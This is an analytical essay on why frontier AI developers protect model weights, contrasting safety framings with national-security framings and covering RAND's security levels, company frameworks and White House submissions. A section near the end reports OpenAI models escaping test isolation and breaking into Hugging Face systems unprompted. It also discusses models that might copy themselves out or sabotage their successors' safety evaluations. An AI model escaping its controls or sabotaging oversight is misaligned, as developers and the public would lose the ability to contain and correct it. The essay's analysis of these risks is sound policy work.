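# How frontier AI developers justify protecting model weights to safety and national security audiences

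## What are model weights, and why would two audiences want them protected?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data while software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's answers become useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can then run the model. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability, mostly keep their weights on guarded servers and sell access to the models over the internet. Weight security means the measures that stop outsiders, insiders or AI systems from copying or altering the weights without permission.

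The developers defend these measures with two arguments. The safety argument is that stolen weights could lead to catastrophic misuse or loss of control, whoever steals them. It dominates the companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards to their models' dangerous capabilities. The national security argument is that protecting weights keeps a capability from rival states, above all China, and companies usually make it to the White House and Congress. Dual framing means justifying the same security measure with the safety argument to one audience and the national security argument to another. It matters which argument officials accept, because a government worried about bioterrorism is likely to write different laws from one worried about China.

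### What a thief gains and still lacks

Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, and that stealing them would be difficult but possible. A thief would avoid the cost of training the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models cost more.

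A thief also gains control over how the model is used. A company that serves a model over the internet can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what customers ask and close their accounts. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and use it without the company's monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, adds that thieves would escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies towards caution.

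RAND named only two things a thief would need besides the weights: the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the design the weights fit into, and a thief might work it out from their structure. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At that rate, ten million tokens, or several million words, cost under $50.

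That price somewhat understates the thief's costs, because it assumes that the machines are already running. Several terabytes do not fit in the memory of one AI chip, so the thief needs a cluster of chips, engineers who can split the model across them, and serving software, which sends requests to the chips and keeps them in use. Free serving software exists, but the best methods for running large models cheaply are separate trade secrets that are not included in the stolen file.

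Running costs also matter more now, because newer models do much more computing while they answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which that computing grows a hundredfold while the computing used for training stays the same. A thief running the stolen model at the scale of today's leading services would then pay far more to run it than its owner paid to train it. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the robbed company could also release a better model and use its greater size to undercut a commercial thief.

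These obstacles matter to a thief who wants to serve millions of users, but they barely hinder one who wants a few thousand answers about a pathogen. Even at a hundred times the $50 cost, that thief would pay only $5,000, though they would still have to find the chips.

### Theft, distillation and download

Public debate often describes four different events as stealing AI, but only one of them is weight theft, in which someone copies the file without permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a top model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The counts probably differ because the developers had allowed the people who leaked those models, or their employers, to have copies.

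A spy can also steal training methods. Toner calls these algorithmic secrets, and notes that one may be only a sentence long and that a researcher may leave the company with it memorized. Most documented losses involve these methods or hardware. In 2023 an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company builds its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage over files that were mostly about Google's AI chips.

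*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of model weights with the theft of methods for building models. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen method may stay useful for several generations of models, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. Securing the weights does little to protect the methods.

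Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Google researchers described it in 2015, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. A competitor who distils a rival's model poses as an ordinary customer, sends it a large number of questions and trains on the replies. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so weight security does not stop distillation, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) observes. The competitor also gets less than someone who stole the weights would, since distillation, as Toner told senators, can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy an entire model.

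The legal position also differs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have all reported distillation by Chinese firms, treat it as a breach of their terms of service. It is unclear whether distillation breaks federal law on hacking, copyright or economic espionage, as the Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). Some of the confusion goes back to RAND, which set out to cover the "mimicry" of weights as well as their theft, and so listed distillation as a way to attack a developer.

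Anyone may lawfully download the weights of an open-weight model. Meta, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and, since August 2025, OpenAI have published such models. Users can study and adapt them, run them on their own machines and keep their data private. They can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. For someone planning misuse, a published model is as useful as a stolen one of the same ability. RAND left open-weight models out of its scheme because guarding one copy of a public file doesn't stop people from downloading another.

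### RAND's five levels

RAND wrote its report to give companies and officials a shared scale for weight security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. One author came from Pattern Labs, a firm now called Irregular that sells security testing to frontier developers. The industry therefore helped shape the scale from the start, which is normal for a technical standard but relevant when a company cites it.

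The researchers listed 38 ways to get at weights, from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. They sorted attackers into five categories by how many people and how much time and money they have, and defined cumulative security levels (SLs), one for each category.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Require a second proof of identity at login |
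| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Cap in hardware how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
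| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The SL4 measure works because weights are much larger than a model's answers. At one megabyte per second, a cap chosen here only for illustration, a three-terabyte file would take about five weeks to leave, while a page of text would take less than a second. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought them cheap and very effective, and others thought them useless and harmful to legitimate work. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously slow a top-priority state operation.

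RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. One obstacle is that no off-the-shelf product can protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and a company that sells access to its model has to connect it to a network. Another is that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, according to an essay written from within the RAND project and published by the think tank IFP. Building such a facility at full scale would cost tens of billions of dollars.

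Trustworthy staff and knowledge of attackers' techniques are harder to buy. A state can bribe or blackmail an employee, or place its own agent in a job, and a private employer cannot investigate applicants as a government does before granting a clearance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of staff vetting as the nearest private equivalent but leaves open whether that would be enough. The most capable states also use techniques years ahead of public knowledge, and companies lack the classified intelligence that would warn them. The draft standard thanks security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic for their contributions, and its task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

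So a company has a sound technical reason to say that it needs the government's help against the most capable spies, even though a lobbyist with no interest in security would say the same. But that reason applies to SL5, and RAND did not say that companies need the government's help to reach SL3. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached SL3 at most by December 2026, according to assessments described in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

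### One lock, two fears

Suppose a model can guide someone with modest training through making a biological weapon. Its developer has trained it to refuse such requests and monitors for attempts to bypass the refusals. A criminal group then steals the weights, removes the refusals and asks the model for help. The safety argument fully covers this case, and the criminals' nationality matters little.

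A state that steals the same file may already have a weapons laboratory, in which case the model's help with pathogens adds less. But the state also gains the model's other capabilities, including finding flaws in software and speeding up research. Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing American AI are mixed, since its government distrusts foreign models and blocks them at home. But those motives are growing, because the best models now give a practical advantage in hacking and some are not on sale for anyone to test. A Just Security article on distillation describes the American interest as keeping such capabilities out of China's military and intelligence services, which applies even more strongly to a stolen model.

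Isolated servers and restricted staff access obstruct both criminals and spies, so a company that adopts them can truthfully cite either threat as its reason. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), contains an example. The company first published it in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy commits Anthropic to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These protections are a set of deployment and security measures that Anthropic first activated in May 2025. The stated concern is a weapon that anyone might make, but the security measures would also hinder a Chinese agent.

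People with different concerns will still disagree about which threat to stop first. Someone focused on safety has to take seriously criminals, terrorists, disgruntled employees, and an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control. Stopping most of the human thieves on that list requires SL3. Someone focused on national security worries most about foreign intelligence agencies and needs SL4 or SL5. They may consider theft by criminals serious mainly because the criminals could resell the weights.

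The two audiences will also want the weights protected for different periods. Under the safety argument, protection must be in place when a model becomes dangerous and last until an equally dangerous model is freely available. Under the national security argument, the weights matter while the model is ahead of what the rival can build. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. Once China has overtaken a model, that model has little strategic value, but it could still help a terrorist.

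The two audiences differ most in the remedies they favor. A developer convinced of the danger can improve its security, hold back a release or delay training. Someone worried about China will see delay as a drawback because it gives the rival time. That person will look to export controls (government limits on selling or sending goods, software or technology abroad), counterintelligence and threats of retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked most important. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, and they disclose that the firm could profit from some of their recommendations.

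### Three explanations for the dual framing

The companies may be acting from conviction, believing both arguments and giving each audience the one that falls within its job. Or they may be seeking support, and talk about China because officials who hear about China are readier to grant money, electricity and lighter regulation. A third possibility is that they want leverage against open-weight rivals. If lawmakers came to see any escape of weights as a danger to the country, a competitor that publishes its weights on purpose would be at a disadvantage. That would be a step towards regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it governs at the expense of the public or competitors.

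The timing of companies' arguments offers some evidence of their motives. If they act from conviction, we would expect them to have made security commitments before there was any political reward for doing so, and to tighten security when tests reveal a new danger. If they are seeking support, we would expect them to talk most about China when an administration invites proposals or Congress can grant something they want. If they want leverage, we would expect them to press hardest when they are losing customers to open-weight models or when officials are considering rules on publishing weights.

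Security measures that slow a company's own research or sales, such as cutting the number of staff who can reach the weights, reveal more about its motives than its statements do. Ordinary security spending shows little, because any firm guards its trade secrets. The IFP essay argues that companies will tend to do too little to protect weights because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because a competitor that spends less on security can move faster. A company that accepts slower research or sales anyway is probably sincere. One that doesn't may be insincere, or it may sincerely think that going first would put it at too great a disadvantage. A company seeking support would rather promise security and let the public pay for it, while one seeking leverage would welcome rules that barely affect it because its weights are already closed.

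Companies' requests may also indicate their motives. Believers would probably request classified warnings about threats and accept duties of their own, such as mandatory standards and outside inspection. Support-seekers would probably attach unrelated benefits, such as quick permits for data centres or preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. Lohn has proposed linking security to such benefits by having Congress demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them energy, financing or regulatory relief. A company that seeks leverage would probably ask for licences or limits on the release of weights.

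A company's stance toward American open-weight developers is the hardest evidence of its motives to interpret. A company that believes the safety argument should object to a dangerous American release as firmly as to a Chinese one, and should not object to harmless releases. A company concerned only with China might support or oppose American releases. Lohn reports that the United States has lost its lead in open models to Chinese companies, whose cheap alternatives undercut American services. That is a reason to want more American open models, but China's military can download those too. A company seeking support has little reason to criticize domestic allies and should mostly stay quiet. A company using the argument for leverage would oppose open release in general, even of weak models. Opposition to a particular powerful release is therefore consistent with both leverage and sincere concern.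 It helps to know whether the company applies the same capability test to everyone, including itself when it publishes its own weights.

These explanations are compatible. A company's leaders can believe that a stolen model might lead to deaths and that China would gain from it, and still choose to say so in the week of a budget vote. Its security engineers and lobbyists may make the same claim for different reasons. Outsiders have to infer motives from conduct, and much of that conduct fits more than one explanation.

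## What reasons do the companies' safety policies give?

Anthropic and OpenAI's safety frameworks justify securing model weights by what a dangerous model could help people do or might do by itself. Neither framework mentions China. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company promised in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to revise it for more capable models. OpenAI was still applying the old thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model Astra had reached the highest one for hacking.

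Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, but Williams and Freund point out that frameworks like it have become a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks' readers therefore include lawmakers as well as safety researchers.

### Why theft undoes the other safeguards

Developers have other protections against misuse besides refusals, monitoring and account bans. OpenAI also lists training a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick it into answering requests it would otherwise refuse), checking customers' identities, and offering the riskiest abilities only to customers it trusts. Anthropic uses separate models, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests and answers, and it rewards outsiders who report jailbreaks.

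Most of these layers run on the company's own machines, so someone who steals the weights does not get them. The model's trained refusals do come with the weights, but the thief can train them away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that whether someone can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. This no longer holds after a theft, because the thief decides which safeguards to keep.

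Theft is also permanent. When OpenAI learns of a new jailbreak, it can change its system, and it suggests judging its safeguards partly by how quickly it does so. It cannot fix a stolen copy, which the thief can also pass on. The copy may even become more dangerous over time, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, which is why OpenAI treats any single test of those abilities as a lower limit. A company can respond by tightening the safeguards around its own copy, but not around the stolen one.

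Neither company sets out the argument in these steps. Anthropic comes closest, by asking developers to show that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a customer and a thief could do the same damage with the same model, guarding against only one of them makes little sense.

In a note on a May 2025 change to the policy, Anthropic said the relevant danger from biological and similar weapons is that large numbers of people get hold of an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any forbidden question, was more likely to cause this than theft. A jailbreak posted online could serve thousands of people, but so could stolen weights if the thief posted them, and no company could then patch the problem. Anthropic's estimate is therefore plausible only if theft is rare or thieves keep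 the weights to themselves.

### Which models need protection, and from whom

The two companies tie security to the following thresholds.

| Threshold | Who or what is the threat | Harm | Security | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Catastrophic damage | Own plan: ASL-3 or better. For the industry: precautions against opportunistic theft | None |
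| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced teams | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Own plan: ASL-3 or better. For the industry: roughly SL4 | None |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The model | Sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely | Own plan: report on monitoring and risk. For the industry: restricted access, code review and monitoring | None |
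| Anthropic: automated research | Any user or thief, and insiders up to the chief executive | Threats to international security, sudden shifts in the balance of power | Own plan: security research and extensive logging. For the industry: roughly SL4 | "Top-tier states", unnamed |
| OpenAI: High | External and internal adversaries | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A set list of controls during development | None |
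| OpenAI: Critical | Malicious insiders and outsiders, and the model | The same scale of harm by new means | A halt until OpenAI has specified a higher standard | None |

A model reaches Anthropic's lowest threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon. The attacker Anthropic has in mind is very different from a foreign intelligence agency, but its ASL-3 protections are still substantial. Anthropic's (2026) web page of policy changes includes an October 2024 plan for these protections. Under that plan, employees would need a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key to get temporary access to the weights. The company would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices.

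Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state from its ASL-3 security standard. It argues that they do not significantly affect the risk because only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal a model. This makes sense if the danger is mass access to an unguarded model, but much less sense if the danger is China, because China needs to recruit only one such employee.

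Anthropic bases its threshold for new weapons on a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom such a team would normally have to recruit. Anthropic thinks that stopping attackers of this kind would probably take security around SL4, which RAND designed to protect against routine operations by leading state agencies. It commits itself only to extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to sharing policy recommendations on detecting such threats early. In March 2025, the company added a related threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. The current wording refers to a well-resourced team, regardless of who backs it.

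Anthropic's policy does consider state-backed attackers at its threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Faster research could upset the balance of power through advances in weapons, energy, robotics or AI itself. Anthropic recommends that developers keep even thieves backed by a top-tier state from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and again suggests roughly SL4. That seems low for such an attacker. RAND thought that stopping a leading state's top-priority operations would take SL5, and stealing a model that could upset the balance of power would surely be a top priority.

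The recommendation now applies to Anthropic. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the company's share prospectus, filed on November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. According to Mehta, Anthropic was still at SL3 at most in December. Its policy commits it to funding and completing ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but not to reaching SL4. Anthropic sets more detailed targets in a separate roadmap.

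Anthropic does not say whose power it wants to preserve when it uses the phrase "balance of power", though the phrase would fit easily into the national security argument. An old goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* likewise refers to state-sponsored attackers without naming a country. The policy also defines attackers in a way few defense officials would. Under the policy, developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime, but developers inside the regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. Read literally, this means a Chinese laboratory that accepted strict rules would no longer count as a threat, while an American one that refused them still would. Someone worried mainly about strategic competition would reject both conclusions.

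### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI applies its two levels to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. The company says it fears this would make terrorism by non-state groups more frequent. A model is High in hacking if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws. It is High in self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024.

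All three lead to the same security condition, but for self-improvement, security is the only safeguard OpenAI requires at this level. The company reasons that AI progress may be starting to accelerate, and that it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, so it wants to have made significant progress on them by then. It does not describe a criminal or terrorist who would misuse such a model, and its argument about lead times would hold even if nobody wanted to steal the present one.

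OpenAI also requires security controls to be in place while it is still developing a model, but requires safeguards against malicious customers only by the time of release. This follows from the theft argument, since a thief can steal a model before customers can use it. OpenAI is consistent in treating the release of a model's weights as a change that can call for a new assessment, in which its testers should allow for users who retrain the model.

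Most of OpenAI's controls are familiar from other industries. The company encrypts data, gives employees the least access their jobs allow, has several people approve changes to critical systems, keeps security staff on call around the clock and brings in outside auditors. It cites general standards for corporate and government computing. It does not use RAND's security levels or say how capable an attacker the controls should stop, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is preparing for a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

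OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a higher standard. It had not written that standard when it published the framework in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, meaning the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without a person's help. OpenAI began applying stricter security controls to its more capable models, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work that did not meet them.

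OpenAI's framework gives the US government an advisory role. OpenAI considers comments from the United States and its partners when deciding which dangers to track. It would also consult American officials about nuclear risks, since much of the relevant information is classified. The "external adversaries" that the security controls should keep out could include hostile states, but the framework does not single them out.

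### Why one company's security may not be enough

Anthropic separates its own plan from its recommendations for all developers, and does not commit unconditionally to following those recommendations, because of what it calls a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers. If a careful one stopped to build protections while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

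The argument has some force when applied to theft. If five companies had equally capable models and four of them reached SL4, a thief who wanted help with a pathogen would go to the fifth. The four would have spent heavily to make the public only a little safer. Common rules would solve this problem. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must demonstrate that their systems are safe and whether they have succeeded. It also asks countries to harmonize any national rules to avoid a race to the bottom, a request that suits a worldwide danger better than a contest between countries.

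But the argument applies less well to theft than to a pause. A company that pauses lets its competitors overtake it, while one that improves its security may lose some speed but protects its model and trade secrets. Leading models also don't stay equal for long. While one company is ahead, a thief cannot get the same abilities anywhere else, so that company's security matters even if nobody else improves theirs.

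Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, if it has or will soon have a model that meets the threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If all competitors at this level have strong protections, it promises to match or exceed them. If, as is more likely, at least one careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to.

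OpenAI's policy has a different kind of exception, which allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model in the same field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same capability elsewhere without it, whether the other developer is American or Chinese.

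Both companies judge for themselves whether their competitors are careless, and both have a commercial interest in concluding that they are. Anthropic has proposed that a third party make such decisions, which would remove the conflict of interest, but until a body exists to do so, Anthropic applies its own exceptions.

### When the threat is already inside

Weights also need protection from the model itself, because a system that can hack and work alone for long periods might copy them to a computer that its developer does not control. OpenAI is still studying whether models could survive, replicate and resist shutdown, and has not yet set thresholds for this. It warns that a model capable of both hacking and long independent work could bypass its isolation and monitoring, and so damage the company's ability to manage every other risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security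 and sandboxing (confining a program to a closed environment) among the defenses against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

In 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards for the tests, and that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring at the time because it had underestimated what the escaped model could do.

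The company responded with security measures aimed at its own models. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and it has added controls to keep its riskier work off the internet. Detectors inspect the internal activity of its more capable models at every token during training and tests that involve tools. If this monitoring leads to a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Network isolation would also hinder a foreign spy, but a company worried only about spies would have little reason to pay for the detectors.

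These measures protect the weights against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company, but a misaligned model could also do harm from inside. Anthropic describes AI systems that work throughout a company and could manipulate the training of their successors, or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. They could do this without copying their weights. When Anthropic narrowed its insider rules in 2025, it similarly reasoned that the danger from models that could automate entry-level AI research generally came from sabotage inside the company and did not depend on theft. Its recommendations for this case therefore mostly concern limiting what models may do and checking their work.

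For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends treating people with similar suspicion. Even a malicious employee with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should also apply to the chief executive and prevent anyone from secretly altering a model. A government worried about China also fears insiders, but mainly those who work for China. It has no obvious reason to fear a patriotic American executive with full control of an American model.

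The risk of a model escaping fits the national security argument even less well. Export controls, counterintelligence and threats of retaliation are all measures against foreign adversaries. Being ahead of China does not stop a model from escaping its own developer, and hurrying to stay ahead could make an escape more likely. A developer would have this reason to secure its weights even if no other country were building AI. OpenAI has also raised this risk with governments, citing the Hugging Face incident when it urged them to set stronger security standards for the whole industry.

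## What reasons do they give the White House and Congress?

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what to put in an AI Action Plan meant to sustain and enhance America's dominance in AI. NITRD, the federal office that published the replies, lists 10,068. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied on March 13, as did Google in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) followed a day later. The Forum is a nonprofit supported by AI companies, whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

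The question was about American dominance, so a company that brought up China was partly just answering it. But the companies had all read the same question, and their answers about weight security were very different.

| Reply | Length | Passages on weight security | Possible thieves | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 pages | A section of about a page, plus shorter passages elsewhere | "Bad actors" and adversaries | Eight security measures, and export restrictions on some weights |
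| Lehane, for OpenAI | 15 pages | A few brief mentions | China and "other malign actors" | Security conditions for data centers abroad, and light export controls on weights or none |
| Google | 12 pages | None | Not discussed | Research on data center and chip security, more sharing of threat information, security guidelines |
| Frontier Model Forum | Roughly 700 words | None, apart from a line about securing models in general | Not discussed | Better testing, standards and coordination between agencies |

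### Anthropic's page on stolen models

Anthropic wrote that thieves would want its models because the models are worth billions of dollars and because they are the product of computing power that the United States has denied to "certain nations" through export controls on chips. It said that stealing even one frontier model could significantly harm the entire system of controls. Anthropic did not name China in this section, but judging by the rest of the document, it almost certainly meant China. In its conclusion, it hoped America would remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries."

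Three of Anthropic's eight requests were about intelligence. It wanted classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could warn each other of threats, similar to the centers that other critical industries already use. It wanted the agencies to work with companies and allied governments to monitor what adversaries can do. It also wanted them to make foreign AI development a top priority for collection and analysis, partly to support export controls. A fourth request was for faster security clearances, because company staff could not read most of this material without them.

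Two more requests were for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write security standards for the clusters of chips that train and run models, and technical standards for confidential computing. Weights are normally unencrypted while a chip is using them, so an intruder who controls the machine may be able to copy them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted in memory during use.

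Anthropic also proposed that the government reward good security through its requirements for buying AI. Finally, it asked that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study the security and control that "highly agentic models" may need, meaning models that can do long tasks by themselves.

Several of these requests fit RAND's finding that companies probably need the government's help against the most capable spies. But none of the eight would require a developer to protect its weights unless it wanted federal contracts.

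Anthropic mostly left the safety argument for weight security out of this section. It did warn that bad actors could misuse stolen models, and the proposed study touches on loss of control. But Anthropic put its evidence about biological weapons in another section, where it told the White House that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had made "concerning improvements" in supporting aspects of their development. It used this finding to argue for government testing of models. The finding would also have been a good reason to secure the weights, and Anthropic's own safety framework treats that danger as a reason to do so.

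Anthropic separately asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights," without saying which weights or what restrictions. Such restrictions would limit where an owner may send a copy, but they wouldn't stop a thief. They would mainly affect companies that want to store or run their models in foreign data centers. In a passage about electricity, Anthropic warned that American developers who cannot get enough power at home may move weights to authoritarian countries that offer cheap energy. There, the weights would be more exposed to theft, and foreign governments could use them for coercion.

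### OpenAI's caution and Google's silence

The Biden administration had already introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which also sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Lehane proposed keeping the tiers but moving many more countries into the top one, so that American companies could sell more AI there. He gave Chinese theft of weights as an example of what the United States should guard against in those countries, and listed weight security among the conditions it could set for their data centers.

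He was much less keen on controlling the weights themselves. "Controls on model weights—if any," he wrote, should balance protecting American intellectual property against helping American models beat those from China and its allies. OpenAI treated theft mainly as a loss of property and saw export controls on weights as a possible obstacle to sales. It did not argue that stealing a model is a way around the chip controls.

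OpenAI came closest to Anthropic's requests when it asked for classified intelligence about threats, including "economic espionage by China." It wanted this as part of a voluntary partnership with the government that would also protect companies from some state laws. Its only other mention of weights was about delivering them to the government, which would probably need copies on its own premises for classified work.

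Google did not mention weights or their theft, and it brought up China only in a passage about patents. This is surprising, because a year earlier prosecutors had charged Linwei Ding with stealing the company's AI secrets. Google did ask for joint research on data center security, chip security and confidential computing, and for the government to share more information about threats to AI. These measures would help protect weights, but Google presented them as ways to protect critical infrastructure and improve cybersecurity.

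Google may have considered theft its own problem to solve. It may also have avoided the subject because the export-control argument supports strict controls, while Google was asking for more "balanced" ones. Google is one of the largest American cloud providers, and it complained that the diffusion rule disproportionately burdened them.

The industry had no common position on China and stolen weights in March 2025. Anthropic argued at length that weights need protection from China, OpenAI made a weaker version of that argument in passing, and Google did not make it. The Frontier Model Forum's reply covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats but did not mention China. The reply had to suit both Anthropic, which wanted restrictions on some weights, and Meta, which published its own weights.

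### Does theft defeat the chip controls?

The United States greatly expanded its export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, which makes it harder for Chinese developers to train the best models. But the weights store the result of training, so someone who copies them gets the benefit of that computing without owning the chips that did it. The copy can also leave over a network, where customs officers can't stop it as they could a shipment of chips.

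The argument also implies that theft becomes more attractive as chip controls become more effective, because a country that can easily train its own model has less reason to steal one. Anyone who favors strict controls should therefore want American companies to guard their weights well.

This argument applies even to models that aren't dangerous. A model useless for making weapons would still contain the results of computing power that China was not supposed to have. A government persuaded by this argument would want companies to protect all their frontier models, including those that had not reached any threshold in a safety framework.

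The weakness of the argument is that a thief still needs chips to run the model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Running the finished model takes only the first two, so a thief would have to run it on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on to use as much computation as training did.

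Suppose, for illustration, that the developer trained the model on 20 trillion tokens. The thief could then process 60 trillion tokens before using as much computing as the theft had saved. A team of government hackers that needed 10 billion tokens would use one six-thousandth of that amount, while a public chatbot that handled a trillion tokens a day would use all of it in two months. The theft could be worth more than the formula suggests, because the formula leaves out the additional training that teaches models to reason, or less, because chips usually work less efficiently when they write text than when they train a model.

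China has enough chips for the hackers but would struggle to run the best models at the scale of the leading American services. In *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025), Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were probably produced in quantities about a hundred times as large. Multiplying these figures gives a gap of about 400 to 1 in the computing power of newly made chips. This is a crude upper estimate of China's disadvantage, because American-designed chips go to customers around the world and China also has chips it imported, stockpiled or smuggled.

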